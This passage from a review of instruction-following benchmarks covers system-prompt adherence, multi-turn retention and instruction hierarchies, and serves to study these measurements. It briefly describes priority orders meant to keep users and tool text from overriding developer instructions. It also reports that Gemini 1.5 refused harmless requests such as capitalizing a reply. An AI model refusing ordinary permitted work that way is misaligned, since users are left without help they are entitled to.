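As a language model generates each piece of text, it gives every earlier piece a weight called attention. Qin and colleagues measured the share of attention that three open-weight models gave the system prompt. This share fell from turn to turn, and it fell faster in dependent sessions. GLM-4 9B gave the system prompt more attention than Llama 3.1 8B for the first three turns and less after that. The two models also switched rank at that point in the share of dependent sessions they had kept free of errors.

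They describe this as a strong correlation between attention and rule-following, but the evidence is three models and one crossover, and the crossover does not appear in the parallel sessions. The share would also tend to fall as any conversation grows, because there is more text to attend to.

Qin and colleagues got a clearer result from another test, in which they relabeled the system prompt as a user message but kept its wording. The attention it received hardly changed, so the system label by itself had little effect on attention in these models. The researchers conclude that whether a model follows its system prompt depends more on its training data.

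### Later SysBench scores

Researchers still use SysBench, often without its session score. *VerIF* (2025) reports only the ISR, and *DUET* (2026) treats the CSR and ISR as the primary metrics. These two metrics don't show whether a model's failures are spread over many sessions or concentrated in a few.

*ImpRIF* (2026) reports all three scores. Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model, reached a CSR of 87.75%, an ISR of 76.84% and an SSR of 55.60%, similar to GPT-4o's scores in 2024. A version of the smaller Qwen3 32B, trained specially on complex instructions, reached 92.31%, 86.04% and 69.20%. Across several benchmarks, that version was level with or slightly behind the strongest closed models in the comparison, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since overtaken.

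Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because the same model's score can vary that much from one paper to another. GPT-4o's ISR was 76.4% in the original paper and 80.2% in *VerIF*, while Qwen2.5 72B's was 66.2% in the original paper and 63.8% in *ImpRIF*.

### Conversations of up to 50 turns

Robinette, Hard and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University tested longer conversations, of 10, 25 and 50 turns, in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (2026). They present their benchmark, VerIFY (a separate project from VerIF), as a response to poor adherence to system instructions in long contexts, but they used no system prompts. The rule normally appears in the user's first message, so the results apply to system prompts only by analogy.

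VerIFY has 28 rules, such as "respond in three sentences" or a ban on using a password in any reply. Each conversation has one rule, followed by filler from trivia questions or everyday dialogues, and only the last reply is scored. Every rule comes with ten final questions, giving 280 test conversations at each conversation length. Five of the ten are ordinary and five are designed to make the model break the rule. For example, if the forbidden password is "green", the user asks what color grass is on a sunny day.

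The earlier replies are written in advance and come in three versions: unedited, edited to always follow the rule, or edited to always break it. All four models tested (two from Google's Gemma family and two Llama 3 models) did best when the earlier replies followed the rule and much worse when they broke it. When the earlier replies followed the rule, the two smaller models did about as well without being told the rule, because they were copying the pattern of those replies. A benchmark that supplies a history in which every reply follows the rule can therefore make a model look better at remembering rules than it is.

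Robinette and colleagues also tested recovery from a single mistake. They took a conversation in which every reply followed the rule and inserted one that broke it, five turns before the final question. Gemma 2 27B then followed the rule in 73.9% of 10-turn conversations, 33.6% of 25-turn ones and 31.8% of 50-turn ones. On style rules alone, its compliance rate fell from 83.9% to 1.5%. The older Gemma 7B did not decline, scoring 55.0% at 10 turns and 57.5% at 50.

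On the security and alignment rules, which are mostly bans, Gemma 2 27B's score fell only from 65.3% to 58.0%. This small drop doesn't show that the rules still affected its answers, because half of the final questions are ordinary. A list of the planets, for example, would not include the banned word "bomb" even without the rule.

Repeating the rule after each detected violation raised Gemma 2 27B's score at 50 turns from 31.8% to 76.4%. Changing the model's calculations to give the rule's text more attention raised it to 81.2%, but the same change cut Gemma 7B's score from 57.5% to 38.9%. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is the relative increase in Gemma 2 27B's average score over the three conversation lengths, from 46.4% to 83.1%.

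All four models are old, but the problem persists. Canaverde and colleagues found in 2026 that accuracy on even a single user-stated constraint falls by more than 11% as conversations grow longer.

### Prompts from real assistants

SysBench's annotators rewrote their prompts heavily, but Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to the originals in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. Their benchmark, RealGuardrails, uses 14 system prompts from assistants shared on OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat, a similar service. They edited these for clarity and added a rule to stay on task. The wider collection averages 5.1 guardrails per prompt, where a guardrail is any rule that a reply clearly passes or fails. One prompt creates Carlos the Duck, who lives in Baltimore's harbor, may answer only in quacks and actions, and has a secret he must not reveal until the user says an exact phrase.

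The benchmark has 239 handwritten tests. Some user messages fit the system prompt and others conflict with it, but none uses technical tricks. In one test, the assistant's job is to write sales emails, and the user asks it to write to Tim Cook for help canceling an Apple TV subscription. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. GPT-4o correctly declined and asked the user for a product to sell.

Another 504 tests check whether the model keeps to its assigned task when the conversation is filled with examples of an unrelated one, such as translation. The examples were generally more distracting when spread over several turns than when put in one message. In a Llama 3.1 8B model that Mu and colleagues had trained further, adding more examples increased the distraction only when they were spread over several turns.

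| Model | Handwritten tests | Distraction tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |

OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 are early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. R1 did far better than GPT-4o at ignoring distractions but far worse on the handwritten tests, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model follow its system prompt. Fourteen prompts is also a small sample, and about half of the handwritten tests add a list of banned words to one of those prompts.

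In a separate stress test, Mu and colleagues took the prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if the user says this, reply with that". The pass rates of all five models fell toward zero as the number of rules grew, even though the test involved no conflicts or long histories.

Some newer tests use longer or deliberately harder prompts, mainly for agents. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF as having 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. These are still less than a third as long as the average chat prompt that Patsakis and colleagues collected. The coding-agent benchmark *OctoBench* (2026) was built by first gathering rules that agents were known to break, then writing requests that would tempt a model to break them.

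## Testing whether instructions from earlier turns are kept

Users set rules too, but they usually add them one at a time, between requests. To test whether a model keeps following these rules, a benchmark needs conversations in which they build up.

### Multi-IF

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval's single requests to three turns. The first message is an IFEval prompt with its one to three constraints. Each of the next two turns adds another type of verifiable constraint, chosen at random, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B phrased as a user message. In one message, for example, the user asks for the entire response in capital letters. The third reply therefore has to satisfy three to five constraints.

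Every constraint stays in force, so the researchers had to remove conversations with contradictory instructions, such as one where the user asks for a short summary and then for at least 800 words. They used Llama to look for these conflicts and had people check the results. They also used Llama to translate the English conversations into seven other languages, and annotators rewrote 15% of the translations. The finished set has 4,501 conversations.

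The tested model answers all three messages, so its own replies become the history. Programs check each reply against every constraint stated so far. The published score averages four pass rates: constraint-level and task-level, each under IFEval's strict and loose checks.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 3, English | Turn 3, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.7% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 77.3% | 53.1% |
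| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4% | 78.2% | 70.7% | 78.6% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.7% | 71.5% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.8% | 62.4% | 54.0% | 64.1% | 46.7% |

All 14 models in the study got worse at each turn. But the number of constraints also grows at each turn, and half of the score counts only replies that meet all of them, so some decline would appear even if the models forgot nothing.

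To look at forgetting directly, He and colleagues followed individual constraints from one reply to the next. Let $s_t$ be 1 if the reply at turn $t$ satisfies a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. They calculated two ratios:

$$\text{forgetting} = P(s_{t+1}=0 \mid s_t=1), \qquad \text{correction} = P(s_{t+1}=1 \mid s_t=0)$$

The forgetting ratio was generally higher between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3, which is the opposite of what gradual fading would produce. The ratio can also rise for reasons other than forgetting. A model that follows a rule 80% of the time at random would have a forgetting ratio of 20%, and a new constraint can make an old one harder to meet. Gemini 1.5 sometimes refused harmless requests, such as one to capitalize its reply, and these refusals also raised its ratio.

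OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had the highest correction ratio, satisfying about 25% of the constraints they had just broken. If failures were independent, a model would satisfy such a constraint about as often as any other. Models instead seem to keep breaking the same constraints, either because those constraints are hard for them or because the models copy their own faulty replies.

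These models are two years old, and the best current ones do very well on this kind of test. *CAPITU* (2026) has a three-turn test in Brazilian Portuguese, also with accumulating constraints. Two Gemini 3 models got all three turns right in 95% of conversations, but the open-weight Qwen3 235B fell from 92% at turn 1 to 68% at turn 3.

### MultiChallenge

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) designed *MultiChallenge* to resemble ordinary conversations more closely. The benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging five turns and about 1,230 words. The tested model receives a prewritten conversation that ends with a user message and writes one reply. A judge model then answers one yes/no question about that reply.

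The conversations fall into four categories.

| Category | Conversations | Example | The reply fails if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The organizer of a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films | Suggests a film rated 15 or 18 |
| Inference memory | 113 | A user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, and later asks for desserts to make for her | Includes a recipe with nuts |
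| Versioned editing | 41 | A user revises a schedule several times, then returns to the plan from before one of the changes | Works from the wrong version |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The assistant has said to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, and the user later asks if choosing a book is the only step left | Agrees with the user |

Only the first category tests whether a model keeps an explicit standing instruction. Inference memory resembles the cat and lilies example in Hy-MultiTurn, and self-coherence concerns something the assistant said. A model's overall MultiChallenge score therefore only loosely indicates how well it keeps instructions.

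In the retention category, the user always says at the start that the instruction applies to the whole conversation and never contradicts it later. This makes the instruction's scope clear but, as in ComplexIF, doesn't penalize a model for never dropping an instruction.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests a case those items leave out, in which the user considers changing the task and then either makes the change or rejects it. Across eight models, accuracy was 5.6 points lower when the user made the change and 8.1 points lower when the user rejected it than in conversations with no proposed change. Accuracy fell by similar amounts, 5.7 and 7.5 points, when a single message contained the whole exchange. The discarded option itself apparently lowered accuracy, whether or not it came in a separate turn.

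To build MultiChallenge, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had one language model plan conversations meant to make an assistant fail. A second model played the user, and one of six leading models, chosen at random, played the assistant. A conversation ended when the planner detected a failure, and the system discarded it if it reached the turn limit without one. Human annotators then edited the conversations and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed. Even with a machine-written draft, each conversation took an average of 73.6 minutes of human work.

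Human graders produced the launch scores.

| Model | Retention | Inference memory | Versioned editing | Self-coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 37.3% | 24.4% | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| o1-preview | 34.3% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.4% | 15.3% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.9% | 17.0% | 4.9% | 25.0% | 14.9% |
| Mistral Large | 21.4% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 20.5% | 14.6% |
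| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 12.5% |

The average gives each category equal weight, so one versioned-editing conversation counts almost three times as much as one inference-memory conversation.

Scale has since changed 54 of the benchmark's tasks, about a fifth of the total, as Gupta and Siegel (2026) describe in *MultiChallenge Update*. It tightened the yes/no questions and removed cases where more than one reply could reasonably count as correct. It also made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge, which brought the verdicts closer to those of human graders. Some of the replies previously marked as failures were probably reasonable, and scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

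By April 2026, the top scores on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard were 75.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.2% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The margins of error overlap, so Scale ranks all three first. Newer models have since replaced them. In March, when the best score was 65.7%, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether about 66% was a ceiling for current methods.

The categories have not improved equally. In the March results, Gemini 3 Pro reached 82.0% on inference memory, while the best score on versioned editing was 57.5% and the average across models was about 38.5%. This fits the Hy-MultiTurn finding that outdated values in a model's earlier replies cause many of its errors, since an editing conversation contains many outdated versions.

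One entry on the Scale Labs leaderboard looks wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without extended thinking but only 37.2% with the maximum, whereas GPT-5.1 scored 51.2% in instant mode and 63.4% with thinking. Claude's drop of about 19 points is more likely due to a problem with the test run than to longer thinking.

Translation also affects models differently. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compares six models on MultiChallenge in English and Russian, and the change ranges from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2.6.

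### AdvancedIF

*AdvancedIF*, which has the same first author as *Multi-IF*, Yun He, uses human experts instead of a language model to write the user turns. Of its 1,645 conversations, 402 are single requests, 736 test instructions carried over from earlier turns, and 507 test system prompts. The carry-over conversations average 7.7 turns and the system-prompt conversations average 11.2.

For each carry-over conversation, an expert chatted with a language model, then wrote a final message and a rubric of up to 20 items for the model's reply. He et al. kept the conversation only if that reply broke an instruction. The model's earlier replies have no rubric.

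The carry-over group includes all four MultiChallenge categories and adds others, such as role-play and instructions that build on each other. In one added category, the user changes the subject completely and the model must not use the earlier context. This tests for the opposite of forgetting, but the published results combine its scores with the rest.

Comparing the three groups requires a rough correction for the different lengths of their rubrics. If a model satisfied each item independently with probability $p$, it would pass a rubric of $k$ items with probability $P = p^k$. Its failure rate per item would then be

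$$1 - p = 1 - P^{1/k}$$

The table applies this formula to the published scores, using the average number of items in each group (7.44, 6.08 and 9.81). All four models used extended thinking.

| Model | Single requests | Carry-over | System prompts | Implied failures per item, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 1.9%, 4.9%, 3.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 2.4%, 5.0%, 4.0% |
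| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 3.2%, 6.4%, 5.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 3.6%, 7.6%, 6.1% |

System prompts have the lowest pass rates, but carry-over conversations have the highest failure rate per rubric item for every model, at least about twice the rate for single requests. System-prompt scores seem to be low because the rubrics are longer. This correction for rubric length is crude, because real failures cluster and rubrics vary in length within each group. The experts may also have written harder instructions for one group than for another.

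Newer models score higher on AdvancedIF. In August 2026, the highest score listed by the company Mercor was 86.7%. If Mercor averages the three groups as He and colleagues did, that is almost nine points above GPT-5's 77.9%.

### The spoken version

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text benchmark's versioned editing category with "voice editing", because people who speak to an assistant can't delete a mistake before sending it. In these tasks, users correct themselves aloud, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." The other three categories are kept, though some of the memory tasks now depend on a sound, such as heavy rain in the background before the user asks what to wear.

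The benchmark has 452 unscripted conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by 47 speakers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, satisfying every rubric item in 54.7% of all conversations and in 65.3% of those testing instruction retention. All the models compared did worse on conditional instructions, such as changing format after a certain phrase, than on instructions that applied to every reply. A conditional instruction may go unused for several turns, so the model has no recent example of following it.

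*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) separates the effect of speech from the difficulty of the conversations by presenting 354 of them in ten languages, both as audio and as transcripts that keep the hesitations and false starts. Muse Spark 1.2 had the best average on transcripts, 64.0%, but the worst of the six main models on audio, 32.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 63.0% to 54.4%, while Qwen3.8 Omni barely changed and led on audio with 60.2%.

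The researchers then replaced some of the audio with each model's own transcripts of it. For Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro, replacing the user's earlier messages helped more than replacing the latest one. Much of what those two models lost was therefore in the earlier speech, although replacing the earlier messages also replaced more audio.

### Scores on tasks chosen because models failed them

The benchmarks differ in how designers chose the tasks and in what the tested model sees.

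| Benchmark | Who wrote the earlier replies | Replies graded | Condition for keeping a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | The tested model | All three | No conflicting instructions |
| MultiChallenge | One of six models, with human editing | The last | At least three of the six models fail |
| AdvancedIF (carry-over) | A model that the experts chatted with | The last | That model's last reply fails |
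| Audio MultiChallenge | GPT-4o Audio or Gemini 2.5 Pro | The last | The model's last reply fails |

Choosing tasks because models fail them is called adversarial selection. As with Hy-MultiTurn, it makes failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. In MultiChallenge, at least half of the six models had to fail each task, so their average pass rate at launch couldn't exceed 50% unless they did better when tested again. The average was 23.4%. The paper's headline finding that all the frontier models scored below 50% is therefore partly a result of how it chose the tasks.

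Selection also puts the six models at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in it. When a judge model graded the replies, Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, averaged 16.9% and GPT-4o averaged 12.9%. On versioned editing, the small model scored 36.6%, against 14.6% for GPT-4o and 26.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't show that the small model is better at editing, and chance may also have played a part, since there are only 41 of these conversations.

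Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge this bias and argue that comparisons between later models are still fair. That is mostly right, although a new model may share some weaknesses with its predecessor from the same company. A harder problem is that tasks built around the failures of 2024 models may miss the ways newer models fail. A model that scores 75% has overcome many of the old failures, but the score is little evidence of whether it has new ones.

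AdvancedIF's filter is milder because it requires only one model to fail, but He and colleagues also warn that their prompts may not represent the full range of real use. For ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues did the opposite and kept a task only if a strong model could solve it. This guards against impossible tasks but excludes any that no model can solve yet.

### What grading only the last reply misses

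MultiChallenge grades only the last reply in a conversation, but the organizer of the film festival reads every list of films, so an unsuitable suggestion in the second reply matters as much as one in the last. He et al. list the same limitation for AdvancedIF, which would miss a model's earlier mistakes, such as a wrong intermediate edit or an answer given too soon.

A benchmark that supplies the earlier replies also can't detect failures caused by a model's own earlier mistakes, because the model didn't write those replies. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated users who revealed a task a little at a time. The 15 models tested, now old, performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole task at once. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on that answer, and once they had gone wrong they did not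 recover.

The supplied replies can even help the model keep earlier instructions. Gosai and colleagues found that instruction-retention scores held steady or rose as the recordings got longer. They suggest that longer recordings gave the model more examples to imitate, since people had checked the earlier replies and these already followed the user's rules. Robinette and colleagues saw the same copying in their 50-turn conversations.

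It still makes sense to fix the history, because the user's later messages respond to particular replies and might make no sense if the tested model had answered differently. For example, a user can't ask to go back to the second version of a schedule if the model never wrote one. Multi-IF mostly avoids this problem because its requests, such as one for capital letters, fit almost any reply, but this also makes its conversations less realistic.

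Grading every reply is also difficult when the criteria need human judgment. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark on supporting people in crisis, originally included clinicians' labels for each turn. The clinicians' agreement on these labels was about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 when they applied a rubric to the last reply of the same conversations. The researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis.

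They also tried giving credit for a criterion met at any turn, which raised the number of criteria met but reduced agreement with the clinicians from 0.81 to 0.61. Some reduction was inevitable because the clinicians were told to grade the last reply. This kind of credit would make no sense for a standing instruction, since a model that obeyed a ban at turn 2 and broke it at turn 5 would still get credit.

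## When the system prompt and the user disagree

Suppose the music app's system prompt says "Keep every reply under 100 words" and the user asks for a 300-word history of the Beatles. No reply can satisfy both instructions, so at least one factor in the pass formula is 0 whatever the model writes:

$$v_{\text{under 100}}(x, r) \cdot v_{\text{300 words}}(x, r) = 0 \quad \text{for every } r$$

Every model would fail this task, so graders would learn nothing about any of them from the result. To grade such a case, they first need a rule for which instruction the model should follow. SysBench always gives priority to the system prompt. This kind of priority order among sources of instructions is called an instruction hierarchy.

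### The order OpenAI proposed

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed an order of priority for OpenAI's models to follow, mainly to stop users and web pages from overriding a developer's instructions. System messages come first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and last the text that tools such as web search return.

The ranking of instructions matters only when they disagree, so Wallace and colleagues sort lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. If the system prompt sets up a car sales assistant, a user's request for Spanish is aligned, because the developer never mentioned languages but would presumably be happy to sell a car in Spanish. An order to become a gardening assistant is misaligned. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, refusing only if ignoring them leaves it with no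 way to proceed.

They also count a request to explain an equation from fluid dynamics as misaligned, although it contradicts nothing in the car dealer's prompt. This stretches the idea of a conflict well beyond cases where no single reply can satisfy both constraints. Some developers would want the assistant to decline the question and others wouldn't care, and a reader can't tell from a one-line system prompt which kind of developer wrote it.

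### From the paper to the Model Spec

In its first edition, in May 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec already gave the developer's message precedence over a conflicting user message, which is the main rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrates it with a tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student. By October 2025, OpenAI had expanded the order of precedence to five ranks, plus a category of text with no authority.

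| Rank | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages | Root |
| Developer | The deploying developer's message | Root and system |
| User | The user's messages | Every rank above |
| Guideline | Default habits listed in the Model Spec | Every rank above, even by implication |
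| No authority | The model's own replies, tool results, quoted text | Models should normally ignore instructions here |

The third row is what most developers call the system prompt. To find the instructions that apply, the model gathers every candidate instruction. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or intent of an applicable higher-ranked instruction, any that a later message of equal rank contradicts or makes irrelevant, and any that look like mistakes.

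This procedure extends the update rule for constraints in force, which covered only changes by the same speaker. Let $C$ be all the constraints stated so far, leaving aside those that have expired or that the user has simply withdrawn. Let $\rho(c)$ be the rank of the source of constraint $c$, let $t_c$ be the turn where it was stated, and write $c \perp d$ if no reply can satisfy both $c$ and $d$. Then $c$ belongs to the final set $F_n$ if it passes two tests:

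$$c \in F_n \iff \begin{cases} \text{no } d \in F_n \text{ has } d \perp c \text{ and } \rho(d) > \rho(c) \\ \text{no } d \in C \text{ has } d \perp c,\ \rho(d) = \rho(c) \text{ and } t_d > t_c \end{cases}$$

The upper test compares $c$ only with higher-ranked constraints that are in force. The lower test compares $c$ with every later constraint of the same rank, including those that other constraints have overridden.

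That small difference can change the response. Suppose the user of the music app asks for about 50 words at turn 1 and for 300 words at turn 4. The developer's 100-word limit overrides the request for 300 words. The request for 50 words no longer applies either, because the user has since contradicted it. If it applied again once the later request was overridden, the model would answer a request for a longer text with a very short one. Only the developer's limit remains, so a sensible reply uses most of the 100 words.

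It is sometimes unclear whether the user is asking a follow-up question or has changed the subject, and therefore whether an earlier instruction still applies. OpenAI advises assuming that the earlier context is still relevant when that is plausible, based on common-sense cues such as the time between messages.

### Rules that users may change

OpenAI separates its defaults by how easily a user can change them. A user has to override some explicitly, but guidelines are weaker and can be overridden implicitly. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

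Each instruction from a developer takes the rank of the message it appears in, so "be concise" outranks a user's request for detail just as "never promise delivery dates" outranks a request for a date. Many developers probably mean the first as a default and the second as a ban. Unless they write that users may ask for longer answers, the model has to infer that permission from the purpose of the rule.

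The order also assumes that the developer and the user are different people, which the model cannot check. Someone might write a system prompt for their own use and then change their mind in the chat. Their later instruction should surely win, but the role labels give priority to the system prompt.

OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and described it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition reorganizes the guidance around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Developers still outrank users, and users can still change the defaults that OpenAI leaves to them.

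Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses an analogy to set a similar order. Claude should treat the developer roughly like a fairly trusted employer and the user like a fairly trusted member of the public. It should therefore follow a restriction that plausibly has a business reason, even an unstated one. Developers can widen or narrow what users may change. When one of two conflicting developer instructions is more cautious, Claude should follow it, whereas OpenAI's general rule favors the later instruction. Some protections for users hold whatever the developer writes. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

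### IHEval's three settings

The *IHEval* benchmark (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models respect such an order, using 3,538 examples in nine tasks. Seven tasks set the system prompt against the user, and the other two involve tools. Programs score all nine tasks, so no judge model has to decide whose instruction should have taken priority.

Each task comes in three settings. The table shows them for one of the formatting tasks, with the wording shortened.

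| Setting | System prompt | User message |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | Write a business proposal for a sweatshirt company. Use at least five sections and put asterisks around their names. |
| Aligned | Use at least five sections and put asterisks around their names. | Write a business proposal for a sweatshirt company. |
| Conflict | Use at least five sections and put asterisks around their names. | Write a business proposal for a sweatshirt company. Use no more than three sections and put square brackets around their names. |

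In the conflict setting, the correct proposal has five or more sections with asterisks around their names.

The reference setting is needed because a model can score poorly in the conflict setting without having obeyed the wrong speaker. It may be bad at the task, or the scoring may be harsh. In one task, the system prompt asks for a Spanish translation, and the program measures how much of the wording matches a human translation, so a good translation with different wording loses points. GPT-4o scored only 78.0 on this task in the reference setting and 38.3 in the conflict setting, a loss of about 40 points. A reader who saw only the conflict score might assume a loss of 62.

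The aligned setting measures the effect of splitting one set of instructions between two roles without any conflict between them. The split alone lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 13.5 points on average. Splitting the instructions raised a few scores, though. Mistral 7B identified the language of a passage 42.9% of the time when everything was in one message and 88.5% of the time when the instruction was in the system prompt, so the reference score isn't always an upper limit.

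| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict | Multi-turn formatting: reference, aligned, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 | 86.5, 86.8, 51.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 | 85.0, 81.3, 39.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 | 86.1, 80.2, 35.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 | 83.9, 69.5, 21.1 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 | 85.2, 87.1, 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 | 88.4, 76.6, 24.3 |

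These are 2024 models, so the scores are out of date. GPT-4o probably led in the conflict setting because OpenAI had begun training on the hierarchy by then. Llama 3.1 70B had the best reference score of the six and the worst conflict score, so general skill at following instructions did not predict whose instructions a model would follow.

The drops are also larger than ordinary use would produce, because Zhang and colleagues chose conflicting instructions that were likely to confuse models, partly by testing them on sample data. On SysBench, GPT-4o scored only about six points lower on requests that went against the system prompt than on requests it allowed.

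### What a second turn adds

One of the nine tasks extends the formatting conflicts to two turns. The user's first message asks for a format that the system prompt forbids, and the prewritten first reply uses that format. The second message either makes no request about format or asks for the forbidden format again. GPT-4o's conflict score of 51.0 on this task is the average of these two cases, which had very different results.

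| What goes against the system prompt | GPT-4o | Average of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| The first message and the first reply | 73.2 | 59.5 |
| Both messages and the first reply | 28.6 | 17.7 |

GPT-4o usually returned to the developer's format once the user stopped asking for a different one. When the user asked again, it mostly followed the user. In the single-turn version of the task, where the user asks once, before the model has replied, GPT-4o scored 49.5 and the six models averaged 28.3. A model that has already broken a rule seems more likely to break it again when the user makes the same demand. This comparison is loose, because the two versions use different questions and the user in the longer version has also repeated the demand.

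The wording of instructions affected the models' responses more than it should under an instruction hierarchy. When the system prompt insisted that its format applied to the entire conversation, scores across the tested models rose from 41.0 to 55.4 if only the first turn conflicted, and from 12.3 to 16.1 if both turns did. On the single-turn tasks, more insistent wording from the user lowered scores. Zhang and colleagues also stated the priority order at the top of the system prompt, but this made no noticeable difference.

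### Where earlier turns rank

Zhang and colleagues rank the conversation history, which includes both the user's earlier messages and the model's replies, below the user's current message. They credit this order to Wallace and colleagues, whose paper doesn't contain it. That paper ranks text by who wrote it, so a user's messages all have the same rank, whichever turn they come from, and the model's replies rank lower. OpenAI's Model Spec also gives the user's messages the same rank, though the later one takes precedence if they conflict, and it gives the model's replies no authority.

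If a user asks for formal English and later for slang, the model should use slang, whether because the request is newer or because history ranks lower. Only one variant in IHEval tests this kind of change directly, with a formatting rule in the latest message that contradicts one in the turn before. The six models averaged 84.2 on it, compared with 85.9 when there was no history. Ranking the history lower therefore has almost no effect on the benchmark's published scores.

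Multi-IF, ComplexIF and the retention category of MultiChallenge appear to support the opposite view because they treat every earlier instruction as fully binding, but they are designed so that no later request contradicts an earlier one. For example, the organizer of the children's film festival never asks for a film rated 18. A model that ranked all conversation history last could still get full marks on these tests, because ranking only matters when two instructions conflict.

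The two views clearly disagree on Hy-MultiTurn. In its cat and quarantine conversations, an early user statement is supposed to limit a later request. If the latest message outranks the history, the model keeps the lilies on the list of flowers and writes the table of quarantine actions, but both replies fail under the answer key.

The argument for giving the latest message priority is that users often change their minds and rarely say so. A model that held them to everything they had said earlier would often end up arguing with them. The latest message is usually the best evidence of what a user wants now, and favoring it also keeps the model from treating its own earlier mistakes as instructions.

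But people sometimes set a rule precisely so that it will govern their later requests. A language learner might write, "Answer only in Spanish, even if I beg for English," and later beg for English. If the newest message always takes priority, the first instruction can't serve its purpose. The same is true of the quarantine conditions, which are meant to limit what happens when somebody asks for a quarantine. A simple rule about order can't handle these cases, because the earlier message is partly an instruction about how to read the later one.

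OpenAI's latest edition leans toward treating history as evidence about intent. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz summarizes the advice as adjusting to the context without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request. This seems better than either extreme, though it doesn't settle the case of the lilies. The cat is strong evidence that the user wouldn't want them, but the user did name them. A model could defensibly list lilies with a clear warning or ask whether the cat still lives there, but Hy-MultiTurn gives no credit for a list that includes them.

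### Ask, refuse or comply

A priority rule determines which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow, but not how it should handle the other one. For the 300-word history of the Beatles, the model could keep to the developer's limit by writing 90 words without comment, writing 90 words and mentioning that replies here are short, asking which period the user cares about most, or refusing.

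IHEval favors the first two. Its programs score the reply against the system prompt's instruction, and for most tasks they also accept the reply with its first or last line removed, so a translation assistant can open by explaining that it only translates. A reply that asks the user what to do contains no translation and scores badly. A reply that translates a math problem and then solves it also loses points, because the solution doesn't match the expected text.

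Zhang and colleagues defend this scoring. They argue that a company may not want its shopping assistant to discuss competitors' products, which it would do if it answered both instructions, and that asking for clarification gives the user's words the same weight as the developer's. They also cite GPT-4o's high scores as a sign that their criteria match industry practice. This last argument is weak because OpenAI trains its models on a similar hierarchy, so GPT-4o's scores mostly reflect one company's choices.

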